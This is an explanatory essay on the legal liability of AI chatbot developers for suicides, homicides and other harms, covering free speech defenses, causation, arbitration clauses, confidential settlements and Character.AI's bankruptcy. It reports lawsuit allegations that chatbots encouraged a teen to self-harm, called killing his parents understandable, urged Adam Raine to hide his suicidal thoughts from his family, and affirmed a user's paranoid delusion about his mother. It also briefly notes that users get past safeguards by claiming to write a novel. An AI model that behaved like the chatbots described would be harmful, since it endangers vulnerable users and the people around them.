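Developers have not relied heavily on Section 230 as a defense. Character.AI had not raised it in *Garcia*, according to an interview in Fortune (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel found in its April 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, that chatbot suits mostly target the system's design, which avoids Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, read a March 2026 decision by a federal court in California, *Bouck v. Meta*, as a sign that the law may not protect content that a platform's own AI tools produce. It was another early ruling, in a case about advertisements, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that it binds no other court. Section 230 now looks like one of the weaker obstacles for families, though no appeals court has decided whether it protects chatbots.

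### Free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over the song "Suicide Solution" after their 19-year-old son listened to Osbourne's music and shot himself. A California appeals court rejected the suit, partly because the First Amendment protected the song. FIRE, a free speech group, objects in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Judge Conway departed from decades of such decisions after only a cursory analysis.

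Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage." However, the Free Speech Center reported that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and Goldman is probably right that this part of the ruling would have been hard to defend on appeal. It would be odd if the government could freely censor a chatbot's political answers because no human had composed them.

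The families can still win if they lose that argument, because speech that leads to physical injury can still be subject to tort law. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to listeners who raced to find a traveling disc jockey, and two teenagers in pursuit forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and said that the First Amendment does not excuse injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act." A chatbot that replies to one person who has just described a suicide plan is closer to the radio station, which could foresee what its broadcasts would make people do, than to Osbourne, who sang to everyone and knew nothing about his listener.

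A widow in one of the Florida shooting suits makes a related argument, that free speech can't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court may have to decide how far the First Amendment protects OpenAI when its chatbot gives a user information he later uses to kill.

### Suicide and crime as someone else's act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which broke the causal link to anyone who had been careless earlier. They made exceptions mainly for those with a duty to watch over the person, such as a hospital or jail, and for those who had caused an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. OpenAI can argue that neither exception applies to it.

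Four of the families in the San Francisco cases could get around this rule by relying on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. They argue that breaking this law is automatically negligent. A law that exists to prevent suicides would make little sense if the suicide itself excused the violation. But the law requires intent, and a court would not recognize a program as having any, so the families have to show that the company intended to aid or encourage suicide. That is much harder than showing it was careless.

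When a user kills someone, the intervening act is a crime against a third person. OpenAI argues in the Florida State University cases that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information. This defense is strong if the shooter could have found everything ChatGPT told him in a library. The estate of Suzanne Adams instead alleges that ChatGPT gave her son his motive for killing her by confirming his belief that she was spying on him. Fortune (2025) described this suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

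### What the company could foresee

A company is generally negligent only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Conway thought that releasing Character.AI to the public created a foreseeable risk. In Florida, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

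Both positions can be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A company that publishes an estimate that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning can hardly call suicide among its users unforeseeable. Whether it should have known about a particular user depends on what that person wrote and whether a person or program was checking. Seeborg added in the Soelberg case that a company might know its chatbot endangers delusional users without knowing that it endangers their relatives.

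This requirement can discourage a company from investigating its own product. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages, and those flags are now among his parents' best evidence. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted warnings that Google employees had allegedly raised in 2021 as support for the claim that Google knew the product was defective. A cautious lawyer might conclude that employees should write fewer warnings. The law partly corrects for this because a company can also be liable for dangers it should have known about, but a jury will find a written warning more persuasive than an argument that the company should have known.

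### Misuse

OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use is weaker than it sounds. In most American states, misuse defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it. Car makers, for example, have to design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though they are not an intended use of a car. OpenAI forbids users to ask for advice about self-harm but also trains its models to respond when they do, so it clearly expects some users to ask.

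A developer has a stronger defense when a user works to get around a safeguard. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability for a company with reasonable safeguards if "the user deliberately circumvents them." But if a user can get around a safeguard by saying in one sentence that they are writing a novel, a jury may decide that the safeguard was not reasonable.

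Misuse can also reduce a payment without eliminating it. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, so a family with a $5 million loss would receive $3 million if the jury put 40% of the fault on the user.

Warnings have helped OpenAI in one case, though it did not involve a death. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company over false statements ChatGPT had made about a man. Quinn Emanuel notes that the court relied on the program's disclaimers and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. Its reliance on those efforts is encouraging for deterrence because it rewarded precautions, but its reliance on disclaimers is less so, since they cost almost nothing and do little for someone in a crisis.

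### Proving that the chatbot made the difference

Even a family that overcomes all these defenses has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the chatbot's failure. This is hardest to show when the person who died was already at high risk.

Suppose that of 1,000 people at high risk of suicide, 40 would die within two years in any case, which is in line with Litman's estimate of three or four in a hundred. If a badly designed chatbot raises the number to 60, it has caused 20 deaths, but nobody can tell which ones. The probability that it caused any particular one of the 60 deaths is 20/60, or one in three. Civil courts require a probability of more than one in two, so without further evidence all 60 families would lose.

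Suppose that, among 100,000 teenagers with no history of mental illness, the chatbot raises the number of suicides from 5 to 15. The probability that it caused any given death is then 10/15, or two in three, so all 15 families would win. The company would pay for all 15 deaths in this group, although it caused only 10 of them, and for none of the 20 deaths it caused in the earlier group.

California juries ask whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but the standard jury instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In theory, courts could solve the problem by awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the company caused the harm. If each of the 60 families received a third of its loss, the company would pay for 20 deaths in total. Some American states allow this in medical cases,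 where lawyers call it loss of chance, but California courts have rejected it.

But families also have the transcript as evidence. The Raines allege that ChatGPT urged Adam to keep his thoughts from his family. If a jury believed that he would otherwise have told his mother, that one exchange could matter more than the 1,275 mentions of suicide. Cases about medical advice may also be easier to prove, because a doctor can explain how stopping an anti-seizure drug might kill someone with epilepsy.

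Lawyers have an incentive to look for cases in which the user had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, describes one in a press release about its October suits. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died. He had no mental health problems on record, and the police found no cause in his family or emotional life. His family says that conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy led him to believe that life was suffering. The lack of a prior history makes causation easier to argue but foreseeability harder, because a boy who asks about philosophy gives a developer little warning.

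Users who send explicit messages about suicide are the easiest to protect because software can recognize those messages. But their families have the weakest claims, so lawsuits give developers less incentive to protect them than to protect other users.

### Suits by states

State governments can sue over harms that no family has brought to court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed on October 14. The eight states share lawyers, and much of the text is identical, but each state is suing in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting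 children's data without proper consent.

Under consumer protection law, a state can often win by proving that a company misled people, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death. The penalties can be large because many states charge for each violation. Arizona, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court there counted each of 20,000 misled households as a separate willful violation, the penalty could reach $200 million, twice the yearly cost of the fix in the example. It is uncertain how courts will count violations, and the count may matter more to the company than the limit per violation.

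However, a penalty for false claims does not necessarily encourage safety. OpenAI could reduce its exposure by making ChatGPT safer or, more cheaply, by promising less. More candid marketing would help parents and schools choose, but it would not protect people already using the product. The states can also ask judges to order changes, which may affect the product more directly than penalties do.

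### Laws that change the odds

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and for referring users in danger to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

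The legal fees may matter most, because they make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take a case over a small loss. But the plaintiff has to show that the violation caused the injury. An operator could also follow every required procedure and still have a chatbot that handles long conversations badly. A second California law, AB 316, took effect the same day. It bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

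The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, defines software, including AI, as a product, a point still disputed in the United States. It also covers medically recognized psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption, which the company may try to rebut. This should help with questions about how a model works, but it may help less with whether a person would have died anyway, which is hard to establish for reasons unrelated to software.

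In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed something similar in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

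Other proposals would limit liability in exchange for safety measures. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies under government supervision certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, contained a similar proposal.

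With certification, developers would know in advance what they have to do, instead of learning it from a jury years later, after a death. Certification could also reward companies for looking for problems, if the certifier required them to test for rare harms and share the results. But a certified developer would have little financial reason to do anything the certifier had not thought of, and certifiers that compete for customers may be tempted to require less.

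Protection from lawsuits is worth only what the lawsuits would have cost the developer. In the example, that is $45 million a year, so even complete immunity would not persuade the developer to accept a certificate that required the $100 million fix. At the claiming rate that the Harvard researchers found, immunity would be worth $4.5 million a year.

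## How arbitration and settlement take claims out of open court

A family with a good claim may never get to present it to a jury. Most people who open a chatbot account accept a contract that decides where they can take a dispute, and few read it. Even when a lawsuit goes ahead, the two sides can settle privately at any time. The company may still pay in arbitration or a settlement, but outsiders learn less about what went wrong, and the next family gets no ruling to rely on.

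### What users agree to

Arbitration is a private hearing in which an arbitrator, often a retired judge, decides a dispute in place of a judge and jury. A pre-dispute arbitration clause is a promise to use arbitration, made before any dispute arises. Users usually agree to it by ticking a box or pressing a button next to a link to the terms. If a user later sues, the company asks the court to enforce the promise, and under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 the court generally has to pause the lawsuit. The user must then file a claim with the arbitration provider the company chose. The two sides usually exchange fewer documents than they would in court, the loser has almost no right of appeal, and the decision sets no precedent.

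Companies often add a class-action waiver. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which can make a lawsuit worthwhile even if each person lost only $30. A user who accepts the waiver promises to bring only an individual claim.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to agree to "final and binding arbitration" and to bring disputes "on an individual basis only." Character.AI's terms are similar. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* reproduces a clause that sends disputes to arbitration "rather than a court," and Terms.Law (2026), an automated review, adds that the proceedings are confidential and users have only one year to bring a claim. Google's general terms have no arbitration clause or class-action waiver. Neither does the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, which ConductAtlas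 found unchanged in October 2026.

| Company | Where disputes go | Opt-out from arbitration | Class waiver | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration | Within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the clause | Yes | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Character.AI | Arbitration | Within 30 days of first agreeing | Yes | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater |
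| Google | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Not needed | No | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | Not needed | No | $100 or 6 months' fees, whichever is greater |

The opt-out does little for someone who comes to harm after months of conversation, because the deadline has passed by then.

The caps are probably the weakest of these terms when someone has died. All four companies apply them only as far as the law allows, and Google exempts gross negligence and willful misconduct. California law voids any contract term that excuses a company from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court applied this rule to caps as well as complete exemptions. It is less certain whether a cap would hold in a case of ordinary negligence. California courts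 have enforced releases that adults signed for gyms and scuba lessons, and a valid release can also defeat a negligence claim by the signer's relatives. No court is known to have applied a $100 cap to a death linked to a chatbot.

### When the user is a child

Character.AI invoked its arbitration clause against two Texas families who sued it in December 2024. One mother, called A.F. in court papers, says chatbots encouraged her autistic teenage son to cut himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee, she said the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. The company's motion, attached to her testimony, asks for arbitration but does not invoke the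 cap, so the court did not need to rule on it.

Minors can generally cancel ("disaffirm") their contracts, and both mothers had tried to do so for their children. The contract had a delegation clause, which left "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration clause was enforceable. Character.AI argued that a judge therefore could not consider the cancellation unless the families had specifically challenged the delegation clause. It also argued that the children had kept the benefits of the contract. Someone had used one child's account on December 31, 2024, three weeks after her mother sued.

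In April 2025, Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration, including those against Google and Character.AI's founders, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). He gave his reasons only orally. A.F. told senators that Character.AI refused to take part once she had filed for arbitration. Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) reports that one family later won a partial award. The arbitrator found that the family's claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and the judge let the case resume in October, six months after sending it to arbitration, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

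Other families could face the same delay. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025), by lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, describes a similar ruling. A minor who disowned "all contracts" with a games company had to make that argument to an arbitrator. The law firm Vedder recommends a February 2026 decision involving the games platform Roblox as a guide for companies that want to bind minors. In *Orellana v. Roblox Corporation*, heard in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a mother said her children were addicted to video games. The judge granted one company's request for arbitration in full and another's in part. Not all decisions favor companies. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025) discusses a Texas case that shows how hard it can be to enforce click-through terms when a minor downloaded the app.

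When a minor dies, California lets the heirs or personal representative disaffirm (cancel) the minor's contract, so Adam Raine's parents could try to cancel whatever he accepted when he opened his account.

### Relatives, strangers and states

In California, relatives who sue for wrongful death are claiming for their own loss, separately from any claim the dead person had, so relatives who did not sign an arbitration agreement can usually sue in court. *Holland v. Silverscreen Healthcare* (2025) concerned a nursing facility that had an arbitration agreement with a resident who died. A lower court had sent his parents' wrongful-death claim to arbitration under an exception for health care. The California Supreme Court disagreed and limited the exception to medical malpractice, so relatives can go to court over neglect of basic care. A chatbot developer would find it hard to fit a product claim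 into that exception.

The estate can also sue for what the person suffered before death. An adult's agreement to arbitrate still covers this claim, because the claim originally belonged to the person who signed. In California, punitive damages are available on the estate's claim but generally not on the relatives' claim. A jury could therefore hear the relatives' claim against a company while a private arbitrator decides whether to award punitive damages.

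Some other states give relatives less protection from arbitration. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that a worker's arbitration agreement bound the relatives who sued over his death. Relatives suing over the same chatbot conversation could therefore get a public trial in California but a private hearing in Texas.

People who never used the chatbot are in a stronger position to avoid arbitration. Suzanne Adams did not accept OpenAI's terms when her son did, and neither did the people shot at Florida State University. State governments can also sue. The US Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency, and Character.AI acknowledges in its arbitration clause that agencies can act. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company on January 8, 2026, according to AI CERTs.

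Arbitration clauses are hardest to avoid for adults who survive, including people who have had a psychotic episode, because they accepted the terms themselves and the claim is theirs alone. Character.AI's motion cites a 2002 federal appeals decision that left it to the arbitrator to decide whether a person had the mental capacity to agree. A user who clicked "agree" while delusional might therefore have to argue in arbitration that the agreement is invalid.

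A company may still decide that using the clause would do it more harm than good. In 2024, Disney tried to force Jeffrey Piccolo into arbitration after his wife died of an allergic reaction to a meal at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex in Florida. It relied partly on terms he had accepted when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the request after a public outcry, before any court had ruled on it. Families whose cases get no press coverage won't have the publicity that kept Piccolo out of arbitration.

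OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in court and supported grouping the San Francisco cases. A company that litigates for long enough can lose its right to arbitrate, so OpenAI may be giving up its arbitration clause in these cases. It could still use the clause against later plaintiffs.

### Small losses spread over many users

Arbitration clauses suppress claims most effectively when each person has lost little. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California courts often refused to enforce class-action waivers in disputes like this, because nobody would sue alone over such a small sum. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule.

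According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a user filed a proposed class action of this type against OpenAI in May 2026, accusing the company of letting outsiders collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The plaintiff seeks $5,000 per violation and estimates that the class includes millions of people. One violation for each of a million users would come to $5 billion. If the class waiver holds, OpenAI will owe money only to users who bring their own claims.

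The arbitration clause protects OpenAI but not necessarily its partners. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration. Google had more success seeking arbitration in the Texas case against Character.AI.

Relatives of someone who has died lose less from a class waiver. Their claim may be worth millions of dollars, enough for a lawyer to afford to bring it on its own, and courts seldom allow class actions over deaths anyway because the facts differ too much from case to case. But OpenAI's waiver also covers "consolidated" proceedings. If a court enforced that term against the relatives, they might be unable to share the cost of experts and document review. Sharing those costs was a main reason for grouping the San Francisco cases.

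### Mass arbitration

Lawyers can put pressure on companies that require individual arbitration by filing thousands of claims at once, a tactic called mass arbitration. The company usually pays most of the arbitration fees, so it can face a very large bill before an arbitrator decides any claim. About 31,000 Uber Eats customers used mass arbitration over delivery charges, and Uber faced about $91 million in fees, or roughly $2,900 per customer. A New York appeals court denied Uber relief in 2022, noting that Uber itself had chosen to ban class actions.

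Companies have since rewritten their contracts. If 25 or more people with similar claims and the same lawyers file within 90 days, OpenAI's terms group them into batches of up to 50, with one set of fees for each batch. Under those terms, Uber's 31,000 customers would have made 620 batches, and at $2,900 a batch the fees would have been about $1.8 million. Character.AI's terms provide for test cases once there are 75 claimants, according to Terms.Law. But in 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the mass-arbitration rules that Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, had imposed on ticket buyers.

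Mass arbitration puts little pressure on a developer over a rare chatbot harm. In the example used earlier, families bring 15 claims a year, worth an average of $5 million if they succeed. An arbitration fee of a few thousand dollars per claim would hardly affect the company's decision to fight or settle.

Few people file individually when the stakes are small. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found about 600 arbitration cases a year at the main provider across six kinds of financial product, including credit cards and payday loans, although tens of millions of Americans had accepted arbitration clauses. Among cases filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators ruled on the consumer's own claim in 158 and granted relief in 32, worth about $172,000 in total. Class settlements over financial products paid $1.1 billion to at least 34 million people over five years.

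Those figures can't show that arbitrators favored the companies. Many of the other cases settled, and the consumers who persisted to a decision may have had unusually weak claims. Employment disputes are closer to injury claims than consumer disputes are, because more money is at stake. In 2011, Alexander Colvin, a professor at Cornell, studied almost 4,000 employment arbitrations and found that workers won about 21% of those that reached a decision, with a median award of $36,500. Workers won more often and received larger awards in court, but the court cases differed from the arbitrated ones. Nobody has comparable figures for chatbot injuries.

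### Why both sides settle

If a claim has a 60% chance of winning $5 million and a trial would cost each side $1 million, the family can expect to gain $2 million from a trial ($3 million in expected damages minus its costs), and the company can expect to lose $4 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both sides better off, and it also spares the family from hearing strangers argue about why their child died.

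A company facing many similar claims has another reason to settle. Suppose 50 other families have similar claims, and that losing the first case would add $500,000 to the cost of each one, while winning would subtract the same amount. Going to trial then adds an expected $5 million to the company's costs (0.6 × $25 million − 0.4 × $25 million). The company would now pay up to $9 million to settle the first case, although the family would still accept anything above $2 million. Early plaintiffs with strong cases can therefore get more than their own claims are worth at trial.

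A company that is more likely to win has the opposite incentive, because it wants the precedent. Marc Galanter, a law professor, argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who are often in court settle the cases they might lose and fight those that could produce rules in their favor. The chatbot cases fit this pattern so far, though there are only two and they involve different companies. OpenAI fought the defamation suit *Walters* to a judgment and won, while Character.AI settled *Garcia* after the judge let most of the claims proceed.

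Fear of disclosure also gives developers a reason to settle. Before a trial, plaintiffs can demand internal emails, test results and incident reports, and can question employees under oath. A judge may keep much of this confidential at first, but documents that lawyers show to a jury generally become public. An engineer's written warning about a model could then support claims by every family whose relative used it, and might damage the company's reputation with customers and regulators.

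### The Character.AI and Google settlements

On January 7, 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The Florida court gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, on a class-action tracking site, reports that the parties reached agreements in five cases through mediation. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, also settled.

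The settlement amounts were still not public in July 2026, according to Terms.Law. It is also unknown how Google and Character.AI divided the cost, whether insurers paid any of it, and whether either company promised to change anything. Fortune (2026) got no comment from Character.AI or the families' lawyers, and Google did not respond to ABC 17 News.

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 the October before the settlements, so pressure from the lawsuits might explain the ban, but the settlement money can't. The company announced its bankruptcy nine months after the settlements, so having Google as a defendant may have mattered a great deal to the families.

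### What other people do not learn

If a settlement is confidential, another family can't use it to judge whether a $500,000 offer is high or low. Confidentiality affects specialist lawyers less. The Tech Justice Law Project, for example, worked on both A.F.'s suit and *Raine*. Its lawyers may have to keep the terms of one settlement secret, but they still know which questions produced useful answers. A family that hires a local lawyer who has never handled a chatbot case doesn't have that advantage.

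To price the risk of such payments, insurers need to know how often companies pay and how much. Outsiders know that Character.AI settled five cases, but they don't know the amounts. An insurer that had covered the company would know more, but it would have no reason to tell its competitors. Arbitration is more open than settlement in this one respect, because California requires arbitration providers to publish the outcomes of consumer cases, including the company's name and any award, though the published data do not explain what the product did wrong.

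Regulators may miss a danger that a lawsuit uncovers. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a car crash in 2010. Her parents' lawyer discovered that General Motors had quietly changed the car's ignition switch, which could turn off while someone was driving. The parents settled confidentially for $5 million in 2013, and the company began recalling cars in February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The case supports both sides of the argument about secrecy, because the settlement kept the evidence from other drivers for several months, but without the lawsuit people outside the company might never have found it.

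Some states restrict secrecy when the public is at risk. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard" unenforceable. A public hazard can include a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. A journalist might argue that a chatbot qualifies. The company would reply that a conversation with one troubled teenager is not a hazard to the public, and that its current model is a different product.

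### Whether a settlement deters as well as a verdict

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1988), in *The Deterrent Effects of Settlements and Trials*, analyzed how settling can weaken deterrence. A company settles only if it expects to pay less than it would at trial. In the example above, splitting the difference gives a settlement of $3 million, so the company saves a quarter of the $4 million it expected a trial to cost. If it also wanted to avoid a precedent, it would settle for $5.5 million instead of an expected $9 million, a saving of almost 40%.

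The counterargument is that a dollar paid in a settlement costs the company as much as a dollar paid after a verdict, and settlements make cases cheaper for lawyers, who can then take more of them. If every claim went to trial at a cost to the company of $4 million, 15 claims a year would cost it $60 million. If every claim settled for $3 million, 20 claims a year would cost the same, so the five extra claims would offset the lower cost per claim. It seems plausible that a lawyer who expects to be paid within a year will accept cases that would not justify four years of litigation.

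A settlement probably deters the company that pays it nearly as well as a verdict would. The company's managers know the amount and have usually seen the evidence, although they cannot tell from a lump sum which design choice was responsible. Other developers learn much less. OpenAI could see that the claims in *Garcia* survived an early challenge and that Character.AI and Google then paid to end them, but not how much they paid or which product change would have avoided the payment. It would need to know both to decide whether a similar fix to ChatGPT was worth its cost.

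## What happens when the developer cannot pay

A family can win in court or settle and still go unpaid, because a company can't pay more than it has. This limit also weakens the company's incentive to prevent harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell described the effect in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company has assets A and may cause harm h. After an accident it pays h if it can afford to, and otherwise it loses A. Under strict liability it therefore minimizes

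x + p(x) · min(h, A)

where x is again its spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident.

Suppose a start-up has $10 million and a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A fix that halved that chance would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year (1% × $100 million) but save the start-up only $100,000 (1% × $10 million), because it cannot pay more than it has.

The start-up would also buy too little insurance. Full cover would cost at least $2 million a year (2% × $100 million), but going without it would cost the owners an expected $200,000. The other $1.8 million of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Some proposals would make insurance compulsory for this reason.

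Negligence again gives the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability does, provided that courts know about the fix. If the fix costs $150,000 a year, the start-up would refuse it under strict liability but make it under negligence, because making the fix would then save the whole $200,000.

The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that the risk of bankruptcy also makes care slightly cheaper for a company's owners, because if the company fails, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its creditors. With a 2% chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of care costs the owners 98 cents. For rare harms, that discount is far too small to make up for the tenfold gap in the example.

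A start-up that loses money every month may be unable to pay even a modest judgment. If it has enough cash for one year and a lawsuit takes four, its owners may never pay the damages.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself.

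Character.AI told the court that AI entertainment was expensive to develop, and that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company's public statement listed legal problems first, with chief executive Colin Adams citing "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

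The available figures support the version in the court papers. They come from Adams's declaration, as reported by 404 Media and relayed by Bot Mutiny. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month in 2026. At 2026 costs, the company would have lost about $4 million a month even with peak revenue and no legal bills. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings acknowledge that legal costs contributed but describe the business as unsustainable even without them.

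Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN story. The auction brought in less than the reported value of those assets.

Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology and for some of the company's legal claims against others. Disney had already hired some of the company's staff, including its previous chief executive. The bid did not include the app, which the company planned to shut down if nobody bought it.

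A buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition then offered $10 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. At the auction on December 1, it raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other consideration. The buyer was less than three weeks old and belongs to the venture fund Octave Fund I, as Faisal reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Both sales still needed the judge's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

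### Where injured families stand

When a company files for bankruptcy, lawsuits against it stop automatically, and families with claims have to seek payment in the bankruptcy alongside its other creditors. State enforcement actions such as Kentucky's can generally continue, but the state can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy.

A bankrupt developer first pays lenders with collateral, up to the value of that collateral. It then pays the costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers, bankers and keeping the service running, followed by certain wages and taxes. Injured families rank after these, alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors. People hurt by products do not get the special priority that Congress gave to people hurt by drunk drivers.

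The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash. At August's rate of loss, running the company from the filing until the end of December would cost more than $20 million, although Disney's arrangement may cover part of that. If $10 million remained for unsecured creditors who were owed $50 million, each would receive 20 cents per dollar owed, so a family with a $5 million award would receive $1 million. Liability insurance could increase that amount, because the insurer's money would normally go to people whose injuries the policy covers.

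The families who settled in January may be better off. If Character.AI paid its share more than 90 days before the filing, other creditors usually could not demand the money back. If it still owed them money at the filing, those families are now unsecured creditors too. The timing of any payments is not public.

The buyer's contract requires a court to find, before the sale closes, that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). If the judge agrees, a family whose child died in September could claim only against what remains of the old company or against someone else who was responsible.

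If a bankrupt developer sells its business free of old claims, families who have not yet opened the chat logs might have an argument that they can still sue the buyer. General Motors also sold its business to a new company free of old claims in its 2009 bankruptcy. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York let owners of cars with the faulty ignition switch sue the new company, because the old one had known or should have known of the defect and had not notified them. A Delaware judge doesn't have to follow that decision.

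### The attorneys general's demands

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for safety conditions two days after the filing. They wanted any buyer to check users' ages with more than a self-declared birthdate, restrict open-ended chats with minors, maintain safeguards for users in crisis, and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They warned in their notice that the existing ban on open-ended chats for minors was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it.

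The first draft of the sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions, as Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The signed version added promises by Character.AI about age checks and user consent, but these expire when the sale closes, and the buyer committed to no safety rules after that. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

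They got at least one concession. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer and that the buyer is committed to high safety standards. But the states believe the company misclassified many minors as adults, and those accounts could still go to the buyer.

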